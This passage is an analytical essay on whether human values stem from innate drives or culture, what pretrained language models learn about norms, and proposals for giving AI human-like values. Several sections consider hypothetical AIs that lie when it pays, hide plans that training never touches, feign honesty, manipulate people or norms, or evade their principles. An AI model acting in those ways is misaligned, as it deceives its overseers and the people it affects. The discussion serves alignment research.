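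Evoked and transmitted culture can produce identical survey results, but their information comes from different sources. In evoked culture, the genome stores the possible responses and the environment selects one. If the genome stored eight complete responses to eight kinds of environment, the environment would contribute only 3 bits. In transmitted culture, each child has to learn the response from other people. Evoked culture cannot easily account for a detailed calendar of saints' days, because no gene could have stored it in advance.

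### How norms pass between people

Children copy other people's actions even when they can see that some are pointless. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed children and young chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a transparent box, using a sequence that included useless taps with a stick. The chimpanzees tended to skip the useless taps, while the children mostly copied them. This habit lets children acquire customs whose purpose nobody can explain.

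On the Yasawa Islands of Fiji, pregnant and breastfeeding women avoid certain large fish, eels and turtles. Joseph and Natalie Henrich found that these taboos cover the species most likely to cause a common kind of fish poisoning. They estimated that the taboos reduce a woman's risk by 30% during pregnancy and 60% while breastfeeding. Women learn the taboos mainly from mothers, grandmothers and respected older women, most of whom do not give toxins as the reason. Probably no one designed the whole list. Families that happened to avoid the worst fish did better, and others imitated them.

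Conformity can make groups diverge without any difference in genes or surroundings. In a model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, a share p of a village follows a norm, and learners are disproportionately likely to copy the majority. The next generation's share is

p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

where D, between 0 and 1, is the strength of conformity. With D at 0.5, a village that starts at 60% moves to 62.4% in one generation and eventually approaches 100%. A village that starts at 40% falls to 37.6% and loses the norm. The two could begin almost evenly divided about which relatives may marry and end up with opposite laws.

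Teaching adds detail that imitation alone would miss. A girl can see that her aunt refuses a dish, but someone has to tell her whether her aunt is ill, fasting or following a rule that applies only to widows. Teaching also passes on norms about rare events, such as how to divide an estate when an heir has disappeared.

Punishment keeps a norm in place after people stop seeing the point of it. Boyd and Richerson showed in 1992 that a group can sustain cooperation "or anything else" if it punishes both those who break a norm and those who fail to punish. The norm need not benefit anyone, so a long-lasting custom does not necessarily solve a problem, although the Fijian taboos apparently do.

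### A society's norms and one person's

Because these processes divide knowledge of norms among many people, a society can have more norms than any one member knows. For example, a priest knows the order of a funeral, a judge knows the exceptions in contract law, and a fisherman knows who may fish where.

Suppose a society has 20 occupations, and each adult knows 5,000 norms, of which 4,000 are common to everyone and 1,000 are specific to that adult's occupation. The society then has 24,000 norms in total. At 48 bits for a simple norm, the norms one adult knows take up 30 kilobytes and the society's take up 144 kilobytes. How much a person can learn in a lifetime limits the number of norms one adult knows but not the society's total, which can grow whenever a new occupation appears or someone writes the rules down.

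A culture's full stock of values includes rules that some members have never heard of and others that they detest, so it is not just a larger version of one person's values. A landlord and his tenants may know the same eviction law, and describing that law takes the same number of bits for each of them, but recording which of them think it is just takes additional information.

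## What language-model pretraining can capture

Developers train language models on text that can include a society's eviction law, landlords' defenses of it and tenants' complaints about it. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text, one word or part of a word at a time. This produces a base model. Developers usually add post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Post-training adds further human judgments, so base models are a cleaner test of what a model can learn from text alone.

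### How prediction teaches approval

At each step of pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Its error is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it assigned to the actual next word. Suppose a story says that Ines denied borrowing her brother's savings, and that when their mother found out, she was "furious". Raising the probability of "furious" from 1/64 to 1/2 reduces the error from 6 bits to 1 bit. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce such errors, which here means learning what Ines wants, what she owes her brother and how mothers tend to react to a lie.

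General knowledge of what people want and condemn lowers a language model's error on new stories, and it takes less room than memorizing every story in the training data. Meta trained the version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights on about 15 trillion words and parts of words, far more than it could memorize.

Pretraining rewards accurate prediction whether or not the writer is admirable, so a model also learns to predict what a swindler will write to his next victim. How well it learns something depends on how often that thing affects the next word. A taboo that appears in only one missionary's letter may therefore leave hardly any trace.

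### Norms and verdicts

Explicit norms are the easiest part of human values to learn from text, because laws, scriptures, etiquette guides and staff handbooks state them directly. Verdicts on particular cases are nearly as plentiful, in court judgments, advice columns and online forums where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested four base models on such verdicts. When they simply asked, the smaller of two Llama models did only slightly better than chance on everyday moral judgments. They then used a method that needs no human labels:

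1. Give a few cases random labels, such as "true" or "false" for the claim that someone behaved wrongly.
2. Propose a label for another case, or change an old one.
3. Score the whole set by how well the model can predict each label from all the others, with a penalty for contradictions.
4. Keep the change if the score improves, and occasionally even if it doesn't, so that the search does not get stuck. Then repeat.

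The labels from all four models matched human labels at least 81% of the time. On commonsense cases from a second collection, Mistral-7B's score rose from 67% to 96%. Base models evidently contain knowledge of moral verdicts that a plain question may not bring out. They did much worse at judging which of two events is more pleasant, where Mistral-7B reached only 60%.

However, many of these cases were easy. The second collection came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and its makers threw out items on which the raters disagreed. Both collections were also online before the models were trained, so the models may have memorized some answers. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) finds that models' verdicts diverge more from people's when a dilemma is ambiguous. Ten values account for 81.6% of the values in the models' explanations, but only 35.2% of those in people's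 explanations. The training text presumably contains the rarer values, but they seldom appear in the models' explanations.

### Trade-offs between values

Text contains a lot about honesty and kindness, but less about how much of one is worth giving up for the other. A woman who writes that she lied to spare her father's feelings is unlikely to add how much bigger the lie would have had to be before she told him the truth.

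*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that models nevertheless develop consistent preferences. When asked to choose between pairs of outcomes, larger models made contradictory choices less often, and their choices more closely fitted a utility function, which rates how good each outcome is on a single scale.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a harder test in *Incoherent Values?*. They rewrote outcomes from that study in seven versions, from least to most attractive, and compared each version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model that prefers curing a hundred patients to some alternative should also prefer curing a thousand. GPT-5.4's preference held steady or rose as the outcome improved in only 41% of comparisons, or 59% when the model could reason before answering. GPT-5.4-Mini, a smaller version, did better in both conditions.

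The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere along the seven versions counts as a failure. But *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) also found little structure when it varied what was at stake, with meaningful coherence in only 5 of 48 combinations of model and topic. These experiments used post-trained models, so they can't show whether the trade-offs were missing from the pretraining text or post-training disrupted them. The base models' trouble judging pleasantness suggests pretraining is at least part of the problem.

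People may also not share a single set of trade-offs for a model to learn. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reanalyzes choices from the Moral Machine and finds that human answers split into three patterns. One pattern, with a weight of 26%, favors saving doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. A model that learned the average of the three could have priorities that hardly anyone holds.

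### Groups who write little

Much of the written record of peoples who write little comes from missionaries, officials and anthropologists. Some literate societies also put far more text online than others. Two 2023 studies documented the effect on language models. *Which Humans?* found that ChatGPT's answers to psychological questions most resembled those of people culturally close to the United States. The study that introduced the GlobalOpinionQA test found a similar lean toward the United States and some European and South American countries.

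Newer models still make societies look too similar. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate how acceptable people in each of 90 societies find 150 ordinary acts, on average, such as laughing or flirting in a particular place. They compared the estimates with ratings by more than 25,000 people in those societies. The models' estimates differed between societies less than half as much as the actual ratings did.

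The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter, and their correlation with the survey averaged between 0.23 and 0.33. If the ratings follow bell curves, this means a model's estimate gives only 0.04 to 0.08 bits about where a society stands on a given act. Asking in the local language helped a little. None of the four models recovered the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even in Arabic.

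The survey respondents were mostly students, but asking GPT-5 about students specifically made almost no difference. Eriksson and colleagues can't tell whether the models lack the knowledge or the questions didn't draw it out. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) cites an earlier result linking GPT-4o's ability to reflect a society's values to digital resources, which makes missing text a plausible part of the explanation.

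The wording of a prompt also affects how closely a model's answers match those of a population. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with the World Values Survey in 13 combinations of country and language. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 the worst possible, GPT-5.4's baseline distance was 0.34. Telling it to answer as a person from the country reduced this to 0.31, and telling it to predict such a person's answer reduced it to 0.27. Prediction also worked better than role-play in two of the other three models. The gains were largest on subjects such as religion and gender roles, and small on trust in institutions.

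Post-training may be responsible for some of the sameness. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) gave models short descriptions of survey respondents from 12 countries and asked how each had answered. A Llama base model's answers varied 1.22 times as much as the respondents' answers. After the first stage of post-training, the ratio fell to 0.59, while accuracy hardly changed. Variety alone is weak evidence of knowledge, since random answers vary too, and the base model predicted individuals' answers slightly less accurately than always choosing the most common answer would. But its overall pattern of answers was slightly closer to the human pattern than any other model's in the study.

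Training on survey answers doesn't solve the problem. Ziaei's most accurate model had this training, but its answers for Nigerians varied only 11% as much as those of real Nigerians. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) likewise found that models improved when trained to predict national answers, but their answers still differed less from country to country than people's do.

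### Rules nobody states

Text can reveal an unstated rule through people's reactions to those who break it. For example, few people write down how long to hold a stranger's gaze, but they do write that a man on the bus stared.

Pretraining seems to be enough to capture everyday social norms in one heavily documented country, the United States. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) uses Americans' ratings of 555 combinations of act and place, such as crying on a bus. GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variance in the average ratings and were closer to the average than the ratings of any of the 555 participants. GPT-5's estimates were closer than those of 97.8% of participants.

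The comparison favored the model, because participants gave their own opinions while the model had to guess the average. A participant who honestly disagreed with most people counted as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that people giving such ratings are largely reporting a shared standard. That seems reasonable for crying on a bus, but it would be less reasonable for abortion.

On a scale from 0 to 9, Americans gave waving to a friend in one's own room an average of 7.7, and GPT-4.5 estimated 3.0. It made a similar mistake about reading in church. Perhaps it misjudged these acts because people rarely object to them and so rarely write about them. The comparison of 90 societies fits this explanation, though it covered only 15 kinds of behavior. The models distinguished societies best on kissing and flirting, which people discuss and condemn, and poorly on talking and reading a newspaper.

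### Innate drives

Text describes hunger, lust and shame in detail, but it doesn't implement them. A model can predict that a man who has eaten nothing since morning will snap at his children, although the model itself has no need for food. The training text includes neuroscience papers, so it records parts of the mechanism, such as the chemical messenger that makes a well-fed rat more sociable. The complete circuits aren't in the text because nobody knows them, and a model that could reproduce their description would still not be running them. Whether an AI needs working copies of human drives is a separate question about its design.

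### Where a model keeps its idea of goodness

A model might predict moral judgments from thousands of unrelated pieces of knowledge, or it might represent them compactly. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of seven base models and their post-trained versions. At each layer, a model's activity is a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists over about 200 scenarios that involved, for example, loyalty, and subtracted the average for other scenarios, which gave a direction in the space of possible activity.

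They did this for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, then measured how well each direction picked out online posts that people had labeled with the same theme. All five directions worked in all seven base models, so they form without post-training, though some worked only weakly. The lowest reported score on one measure is 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet when the researchers pushed a model's activity along a direction, its answers to a moral questionnaire shifted as expected in 68 of 70 combinations of model and theme, so the directions do influence what the models write.

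A direction v gives any activity h a score:

score = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ.

In the eight-billion-weight Llama model, n is 4,096, so a direction for goodness would take 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number, about a millionth of the network's 8 gigabytes. But like the direction for "elephant", it depends on what training has stored in the other weights. In a network with random weights, the same 4,096 numbers would not correspond to any particular concept.

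K(goodness | network) may therefore be at most a few kilobytes even if K(goodness) is far larger. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the network the concept relies on.

People can find the direction for a moral concept in a trained model by supplying even less information than the direction itself contains. Yu and colleagues sorted about 1,200 scenarios into six categories (the five themes and one for mere conventions). Choosing among six categories takes 2.6 bits, so the labels carry at most about 3,100 bits, or less than 400 bytes, not counting the wording of the scenarios.

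### Predicting a value and holding it

Neither accurate prediction nor a compact representation shows that a model is motivated by human values. A con artist needs to know what his victims consider fair, but he doesn't need to care about it. To hold a value, a system has to act on it with some consistency, including when other considerations favor acting differently.

It is hard to say what a base model's own values would be. On one view that Ajayi and colleagues summarize, pretraining teaches a model many possible characters, and a conversation leads it to play one of them. The same base model can continue a sermon or a ransom note. This also makes it awkward to measure a base model's values with a questionnaire, and *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) scores models only after post-training.

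Pretraining leaves some general leanings in a model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines reward models, which score possible answers so that post-training can favor the better ones. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Llama gave its highest scores to forms of "freedom", and one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest to forms of "love", although the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences. The researchers found a matching difference in the pretrained models, with Llama more inclined toward words about achievement and Gemma toward words about relationships. A bias toward certain words is much less than a motive, but it can affect which answers post-training rewards.

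Post-training changes the values expressed in models' answers. *Value Drifts* (2025) traces how it can shift a model's answers from neutrality to support on questions such as whether to stop immigration. Recent models predict people's judgments very well, but improving at prediction evidently doesn't make a model's own answers more typical. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that the moral judgments of more capable models differed more from those of a representative human sample.

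*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates prediction from choice more directly. It gives six post-trained models scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime by a stranger, colleague, friend or relative, and asks whether reporting it is right, whether people do report it and whether the model would. The models nearly always judged reporting to be right, but predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the culprit was close to the witness. The models' stated decisions followed their moral judgments rather than their predictions about people.

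*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares the values that models endorse on a questionnaire with the choices they make in described situations, and finds an average correlation of 0.32. The correlation for 47 human participants was 0.41, so people aren't much more consistent by this measure. But both tests record only statements, and neither requires the real sacrifices that people face in daily life.

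### Ideals and conduct

One might object that text gives a flattering picture of humanity. Eulogies leave out affairs, companies publish their codes of ethics but not their violations, and few people post about keeping a wallet they found. A model trained on such text could learn the values people profess but not those that guide their behavior.

People write about how they behave as well as about their ideals, in novels about adulterers, complaints about landlords, confessions, diaries and trial transcripts. The crime-reporting experiment suggests that models learn from both kinds of text. When a best friend burgles a house, OpenAI's o3-mini classifies reporting him as right but predicts that people often don't, because of loyalty. There is little evidence that such predictions are accurate. The researchers had four people review 80 scenarios, but asked them whether each crime should be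 reported, which is a question about ideals.

Alizadeh and colleagues also compared statements such as "women should have the right to equal pay" with "women have the right to equal pay". Models rejected the "should" versions less often, which the researchers take as a sign that the models have learned human aspirations against prejudice. Their test counts every rejection as bias, but some people lack some of these rights in some countries, so a model that rejects a "have" statement may be describing the world correctly.

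Stories and complaints are distorted too. Murder is far more common in fiction than in life, and a tenant whose boiler works has no reason to write about it. These errors may not cancel out people's flattering descriptions of themselves. How much this matters depends on whether the aim is to capture people's desires or their considered judgments. A man who eats meat and writes that he shouldn't has left a fairly good record of his considered judgment, even if it is a poor guide to what he eats.

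### Situations no writer has faced

People care about many things they have never encountered or mentioned. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, though he has never met the cousin and knows nothing about the cousin's experience with scorpions. He infers this from more basic values, such as health. He argues that an AI could similarly infer people's values about new technologies and disasters, because many values are means to other values.

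In his scheme, the value of an outcome o is what it is worth in itself, r(o), plus its effects on other outcomes the person cares about. For an effect x that either happens or doesn't, the contribution is

[V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)].

Suppose Miriam rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. The lower risk is worth (−100) × (−0.06), or 6, to her. If she rates a sore arm at −1, she values the vaccination at 5. The same reasoning applies when inferring her values from her choices. Someone who sees only that she got vaccinated, and concludes that she enjoys injections, will predict her next choice badly.

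Text is well suited to this kind of inference because writers often give their reasons. A model that has learned why people avoid scorpions, floods and poisoned wells can make a good guess about whether they would avoid a new toxin. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI using this scheme should do when a value rests on a false belief, as with a smoker who thinks cigarettes are harmless.

A new situation can also bring basic values into conflict. A drug that removed all memory of a dead child would also remove the grief. Most parents want both to suffer less and to remember their children. Those two facts are not enough to determine how many would take the drug, or whether they should, and no one has yet had to choose. To predict what parents would do, we would need to know how people weigh one basic value against another, which they seldom write down even for choices they have made.

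## What each accounting implies for copying human values into AI

An AI that learned human values only from text would have gaps, especially in how it weighed one value against another. Its builders might instead try to copy the process that produces such judgements in people. Which plan makes more sense depends on where the information in human values comes from:

- If innate drives supply the essential content, builders should reproduce those drives and give the AI a human-like upbringing.
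- If learning and culture supply it, builders should have the AI learn people's finished values from human records.
- If both supply something essential, builders need the drives as well as the records.

Estimates of size alone can't settle the choice, because a gigabyte of publicly available data is easier to copy into an AI than a kilobyte that nobody has discovered.

### Rebuilding the drives

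Wentworth's plan is to work out the generators of human values and then give an AI data similar to what people grow up with. Byrnes has gone furthest in asking what this would involve. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he imagines that someone has worked out how the cortex learns and has built a capable AI on the same principles. The AI doesn't care about people and lies whenever it benefits from lying, so its programmers ask Byrnes what reward function to give it.

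In a recorded talk, Byrnes argued that we should expect this indifference by default. An AI probably needs something like curiosity to become intelligent, but it doesn't need compassion, so programmers would have to add compassion on purpose.

To do that, they would need to know which brain circuits make people care about one another. Byrnes proposes that the steering subsystem has a signal that roughly means "I am thinking about another person". When the signal comes on, the brain briefly stops attending to the state of its own body. Any feeling the cortex represents then probably belongs to the other person, and the steering subsystem can react to it. If your friend has just burned her hand, the reaction is unpleasant, and you want to help her.

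A third version of his preprint on this account appeared in May 2026. Nobody has found the signal, but Byrnes guesses in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that it comes from a small group of cells in the front of the hypothalamus. He is confident that animals have innate detectors for their own species, but much less confident about how people's social instincts work.

Animal experiments have identified some simpler circuits. In Asterisk, the neuroscience and AI researcher Adam Marblestone points to cells in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase socializing afterward, and to others that help control mating. These circuits affect when a mouse seeks company, but they don't explain why a person wants an absent friend to be happy.

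Marblestone thinks that testing Byrnes's ideas properly would take brain-mapping megaprojects, new research groups and more than a few years. He suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts. Research on voles shows why this could be useful. Male prairie voles bond with one partner and male meadow voles usually don't, but in 2004 Miranda Lim and her colleagues got meadow voles to prefer a partner by adding extra receptors for the hormone vasopressin to part of the forebrain. Researchers can also misjudge what a single gene does. They long thought that prairie voles needed oxytocin receptors to form bonds, but in 2023 a team bred prairie voles without them and the animals still bonded.

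The mapping would be a very large job. In 2025 a consortium published the wiring of one cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex, which contains about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. The human hypothalamus is about 4,000 times that volume. Even a complete map would not explain what the circuits do. Researchers have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986 and still can't predict all of its behavior.

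### From circuits to a reward function

If Byrnes is right, the reward function could be short. A simplified version is

reward = L × v × (s + aT).

Here v is how good or bad the AI thinks a person feels. L is 1 for someone it likes and −1 for an enemy. T is 1 if that person is thinking about the AI, and 0 otherwise. The numbers s and a set the strength of what Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward (pleasure when a friend feels good) and Approval Reward (extra pleasure when the friend feels good while thinking about you). When L is −1, the formula produces pleasure in an enemy's suffering and a desire to pick fights. Byrnes would leave out both of these reactions by keeping L at zero or above.

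Nearly all the difficulty is in v, L and T. To calculate v, the program has to find the part of the AI's learned world model that represents a person's feelings. Byrnes considers giving the AI emotions of its own so that it can recognize them in others. He leans toward letting it watch many videos of people and then having programmers search its network for the concepts it has formed. He doubts that anyone could write the concepts by hand, because a concept such as joy consists mostly of its links to everything else. A detailed model of human emotions would help with each of these approaches, but he says nobody has one.

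The strengths of these rewards matter too. An AI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Approval Reward should counteract this, since people would hate the plan and the AI would care what they thought. Byrnes reasons that very weak sympathy would do nothing and very strong sympathy would override everything else, so some strength in between should work, though he admits he doesn't know what it is.

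### A learner and an upbringing to match

Human drives evolved to train a brain that never stops learning. Marblestone notes that no current AI learns fully continuously. He grants that if language models can become generally intelligent without learning this way, Byrnes's theory would contribute little to AI safety. Even among systems that learn continuously, the same reward could produce kindness in one and something else in another.

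An AI would also lack a human body, and it might think much faster than a person. If it ran a thousand times as fast, a parent's one-second delay in answering would seem to it like about 17 minutes. The experiment on quail chicks showed that the timing of a response can matter as much as the sound. Builders could slow the AI down during its childhood, but they don't know which other details of a human childhood they would have to reproduce.

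Byrnes suggests that an AI could acquire sympathy by watching videos, but would need live people to teach it to care about approval. Programmers could choose whose approval it sought. The danger is that the AI would learn to seem honest without being honest, because listeners react to how honest it seems.

He therefore prefers to start with an innate dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding, which he hopes would grow into pride in telling the truth. He thinks his own scrupulous honesty developed this way, but one person's view of his own childhood is weak evidence for how to train an AI. He also acknowledges that he may like the idea because it resembles him.

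### The argument from crude genetic rewards

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope think that the task is much easier than this. In 2023 they wrote a joint essay called *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Belrose had already made the argument about genes in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023):

1. The brain's innate reward signals are simple enough to fit in the genome, and easy to trick.
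2. They still reliably give people empathy for friends, parental feelings and other lasting motives.
3. Engineers can adjust an AI's internal workings more precisely than these signals adjust a brain.
4. So engineers should be able to give an AI similar motives, at least up to human-level intelligence.

She adds that developers already use learned reward functions far too large to fit in the genome.

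Byrnes replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). He agrees that the drives are simple compared with a trained network and guesses that those related to compassion would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode. But he asks why it matters that a simple solution exists if nobody knows what it is.

One commenter answered that simple drives should take less theory and less trial and error to find, especially if researchers can experiment on AIs and look inside them. This is true only if the experiments give good feedback. A program with 500 lines of 40 characters has 160,000 bits, and blind search is hopeless even for a program of 100 bits, which has about 10³⁰ possible versions. Researchers would need to recognize when a design was partly right, but an AI that is becoming kinder may look much like one that is only getting better at seeming kind.

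### Cruelty and psychopathy

People reliably grow up caring about some other people, but often not about everyone. Belrose lists revenge among the motives that the reward system produces. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in Poland told his men that the older ones need not take part in shooting the Jews of Józefów. The historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen of some 500 men stepped forward at once to be excused. Many men in the battalion were middle-aged and had families, and it is unlikely that most of them lacked the usual innate drives.

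In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes traces compassion and dehumanization to the same drive. Sympathy depends on whom the brain treats as a fellow human and a friend, and people sometimes shut out another person's suffering because it is unpleasant to feel. An AI with this drive might care as little about people as people do about bacteria, or waste resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

Engineers could copy human drives selectively. They could omit spite, as Byrnes recommends, and tune the AI to respond to human faces and voices. That seems sensible, but it weakens the argument from human reliability, because a mind with only the kinder drives has no evolutionary track record.

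An ordinary home is evidently not always enough to make someone care about others. By the strictest common test, perhaps 1% of adults have psychopathy, which is defined by callousness and a lack of guilt. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes attributes sociopathy mainly to weak Approval Reward and weak Sympathy Reward. Twin research suggests that genes are partly responsible. Essi Viding and her colleagues estimated in 2005 that genes explained about two-thirds of the gap in callousness between the most callous seven-year-olds and the average child.

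A 1% failure rate would be high for a technology, even though it is low for a family. If each new AI had an independent 1% chance of turning out this way, the chance that at least one of a hundred did would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Unlike parents, engineers can test many AIs and copy only the best one. But their tests would have to distinguish AIs that care about people from AIs that only know what a caring person would do.

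### Finer tools

Belrose's case for better tools rests on gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. It changes each weight w by

Δw = −η ∂L/∂w,

where L now stands for the network's error and η for the size of the step. The method can adjust every weight in the direction that reduces the error, and no parent can do anything like that to a child's brain.

This precision helps only if L measures the right thing. Developers often base L on a reward model that has learned which of an AI's answers people prefer. Byrnes points out that such a model approximates adults' preferences, not innate drives. The drive behind laughter, for example, may combine hormone levels with signs of mild danger, which is very different from an adult's sense of humor. If training on feedback works well, that supports learning adult values from people, but it isn't evidence that anyone has reproduced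 the innate drives.

Belrose also claims that if an AI were secretly planning to kill you, gradient descent would detect the plan and make it less likely. This holds if the plan affects L. If the weights behind the plan change the AI's behavior only in situations that never come up in training, ∂L/∂w is zero and the rule does not change them. Belrose replies that gradient descent favors the simplest solution that performs well, so it is unlikely to produce a secret plan in the first place.

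Byrnes objects that a person can have a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it. He suspects that an AI built like a brain would have the same problem, because reward learning edits desires more crudely than gradient descent does. In the comments on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Belrose asks why anyone would expect the human reward system to erase all such desires. She says her argument covers any AI whose makers directly optimize its internal workings, and that they can test an AI that keeps learning by letting it learn in various environments. Such tests would catch changes that appear quickly, but Byrnes is more worried about an AI that spends years learning new trades on the job, whose values could shift in ways that a short trial would miss.

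### Care without the threat of punishment

Belrose concedes that many people are selfish when they can get away with it, and a very powerful AI could get away with a lot. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, compares relying on an AI's good behavior in training to trusting squirrels that someone has trained to reproduce. Because the squirrels can't invent birth control, their behavior doesn't show whether they would use it if they could.

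Belrose rejects comparisons of this kind because her claim is that people pursue the values their reward systems predictably produce, not that they pursue evolution's goals. She thinks an anthropologist 100,000 years ago could have noticed empathy, parental care and revenge and correctly predicted that they would last. These traits have lasted through an enormous growth in human power. But most of that power belongs to humanity as a whole, and nearly everyone still lives among people who can punish them.

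Byrnes argues both sides in an imaginary dialogue. His pessimist says that Byrnes, when tempted to lie, pictures someone finding out. An AI that could lie with no risk of discovery would lose that restraint, and one that craved admiration might alter people's brains to get more of it. His optimist answers that people also behave well out of pride. Some care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom they can manipulate. The optimist adds that Lee Kuan Yew governed Singapore for 30 years and stayed "pretty sane and humble", though this is one debatable case. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AI's builders set them up correctly.

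Parents are a better example than politicians, because a newborn can't punish its mother and she usually looks after it anyway. Marblestone reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has become more hopeful for this reason. But parental care evolved to benefit a parent's own children, and some parents neglect theirs. Marblestone also warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not help anyone steer a superintelligence.

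### Empowerment as a shorter specification

The AI researcher Jacob Cannell proposes a way to avoid most of this work. He argues that people's desires for power, knowledge and status, and even for fun, mostly come from a single drive for empowerment, the ability to affect what happens next. Researchers define it as the greatest possible mutual information between actions A and the situation S that results:

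empowerment = max I(A;S),

where the maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions. Someone who must leave a room by one of four doors, each leading somewhere different, has 2 bits of empowerment. Locking two of the doors leaves 1 bit. A dead person has none, so a drive for empowerment could make people fear death as soon as they understood it, without any gene for the concept of death. That would be a neat solution to Turner's problem.

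Cannell concludes that a safe AI wouldn't need a detailed model of human values, since it could empower people and let them pursue whatever they value. If this worked, the builders could leave out details such as food preferences and funeral customs, and would have to specify far fewer bits.

He makes exceptions for sexual attraction and for empathy and love, but empathy and love are what an AI most needs if it is to care about anyone. He accepts that an AI driven to empower itself would be dangerous. He also notes that selfish and altruistic agents both seek power, which makes them hard to tell apart by what they say and do.

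Aiming the AI at human empowerment raises further problems. It has to decide whose options count when a landlord and a tenant both want control of a flat. It also has no reason to respect a choice that reduces someone's options, such as a woman's decision to take vows in a convent, because she would be more empowered if the AI stopped her. And because the formula counts every way a person could act, however unlikely, an AI could talk everyone into doing nothing without lowering its score. Fixing these faults means stating which options matter and what kinds of persuasion are acceptable, which puts back much of the information the proposal was meant to leave out.

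### Finished values and how people revise them

Learning from records avoids the search for brain circuits, but people's values keep changing. If V is what someone values now and E is what happens to them next, their later values are U(V, E), where U is how they change their mind. Two people can agree on every case so far and still differ in U. Suppose both keep their promises, one to protect his reputation and the other because she hates to let people down. Their answers may match until each makes a secret promise to someone who then dies, because he could then break his without harming his reputation.

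Diaries, debates and memoirs describe many changes of mind, so a model can learn to predict them, but it is less clear that an AI should copy them. Byrnes gives the example of people who think of bees as automatons until they read a blog post, or until their friends start to care about bees. Others stop caring about bees, perhaps partly because indifference feels better. An AI that revised its values exactly as people do would also copy changes that came from peer pressure or convenient excuses, and the records don't mark which changes were improvements.

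The AI could instead stop revising. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes discusses ending updates to an AI's desires because further training might fit them too closely to a flawed reward. But an AI that learned the settled views of a slaveholding society in 1750 and then stopped would still hold them. An AI that kept learning from people's approval could influence those people. Byrnes's pessimist worries that an AI might gradually shift social norms until they permitted what it had wanted all along.

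Innate drives may limit how far people can revise their values, as they seem to do among teenagers at religious schools. An AI that acquired finished values without the drives behind them might have no comparable limit, though this is speculation.

Perhaps an AI doesn't need a copy of human values. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that its motives only have to together produce safe behavior in the dangerous situations it actually meets. That requires much less than copying human values. The essay acknowledges that it doesn't resolve the concern that an AI with long-term goals would find a way around its other principles.

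### Combining the approaches

If drives and culture both matter, builders could use records to teach an AI what people feel and value, and a reward function to make it care. Byrnes's plan to search a video-trained network for concepts of emotion already includes some of this. The weak point is the connection between what the AI learns and what it is rewarded for. If programmers attached the reward to the concept of people looking happy, rather than being happy, the AI could understand human values very well and still pursue the wrong thing.

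| Approach | What builders must specify | What comes from data | Main way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like drives and upbringing | Social drives as a reward function, a learning system that suits them, and the right kind of childhood | Language, customs and attachments | The drives produce different motives in a mind with another kind of experience or far more power |
| Finished values from records | Whose records count, and how the AI may revise what it learns | Norms, verdicts and some priorities | The AI predicts human values without holding them, or keeps values that people later reject |
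| Drives combined with records | The drives, and which learned concepts should trigger them | Knowledge of people's feelings and norms | The reward attaches to the appearance of what people value |
| Human empowerment | Whose options count, over what period, and which kinds of influence are acceptable | How actions change people's options | The AI protects options that people want to give up, or manipulates how they use the rest |
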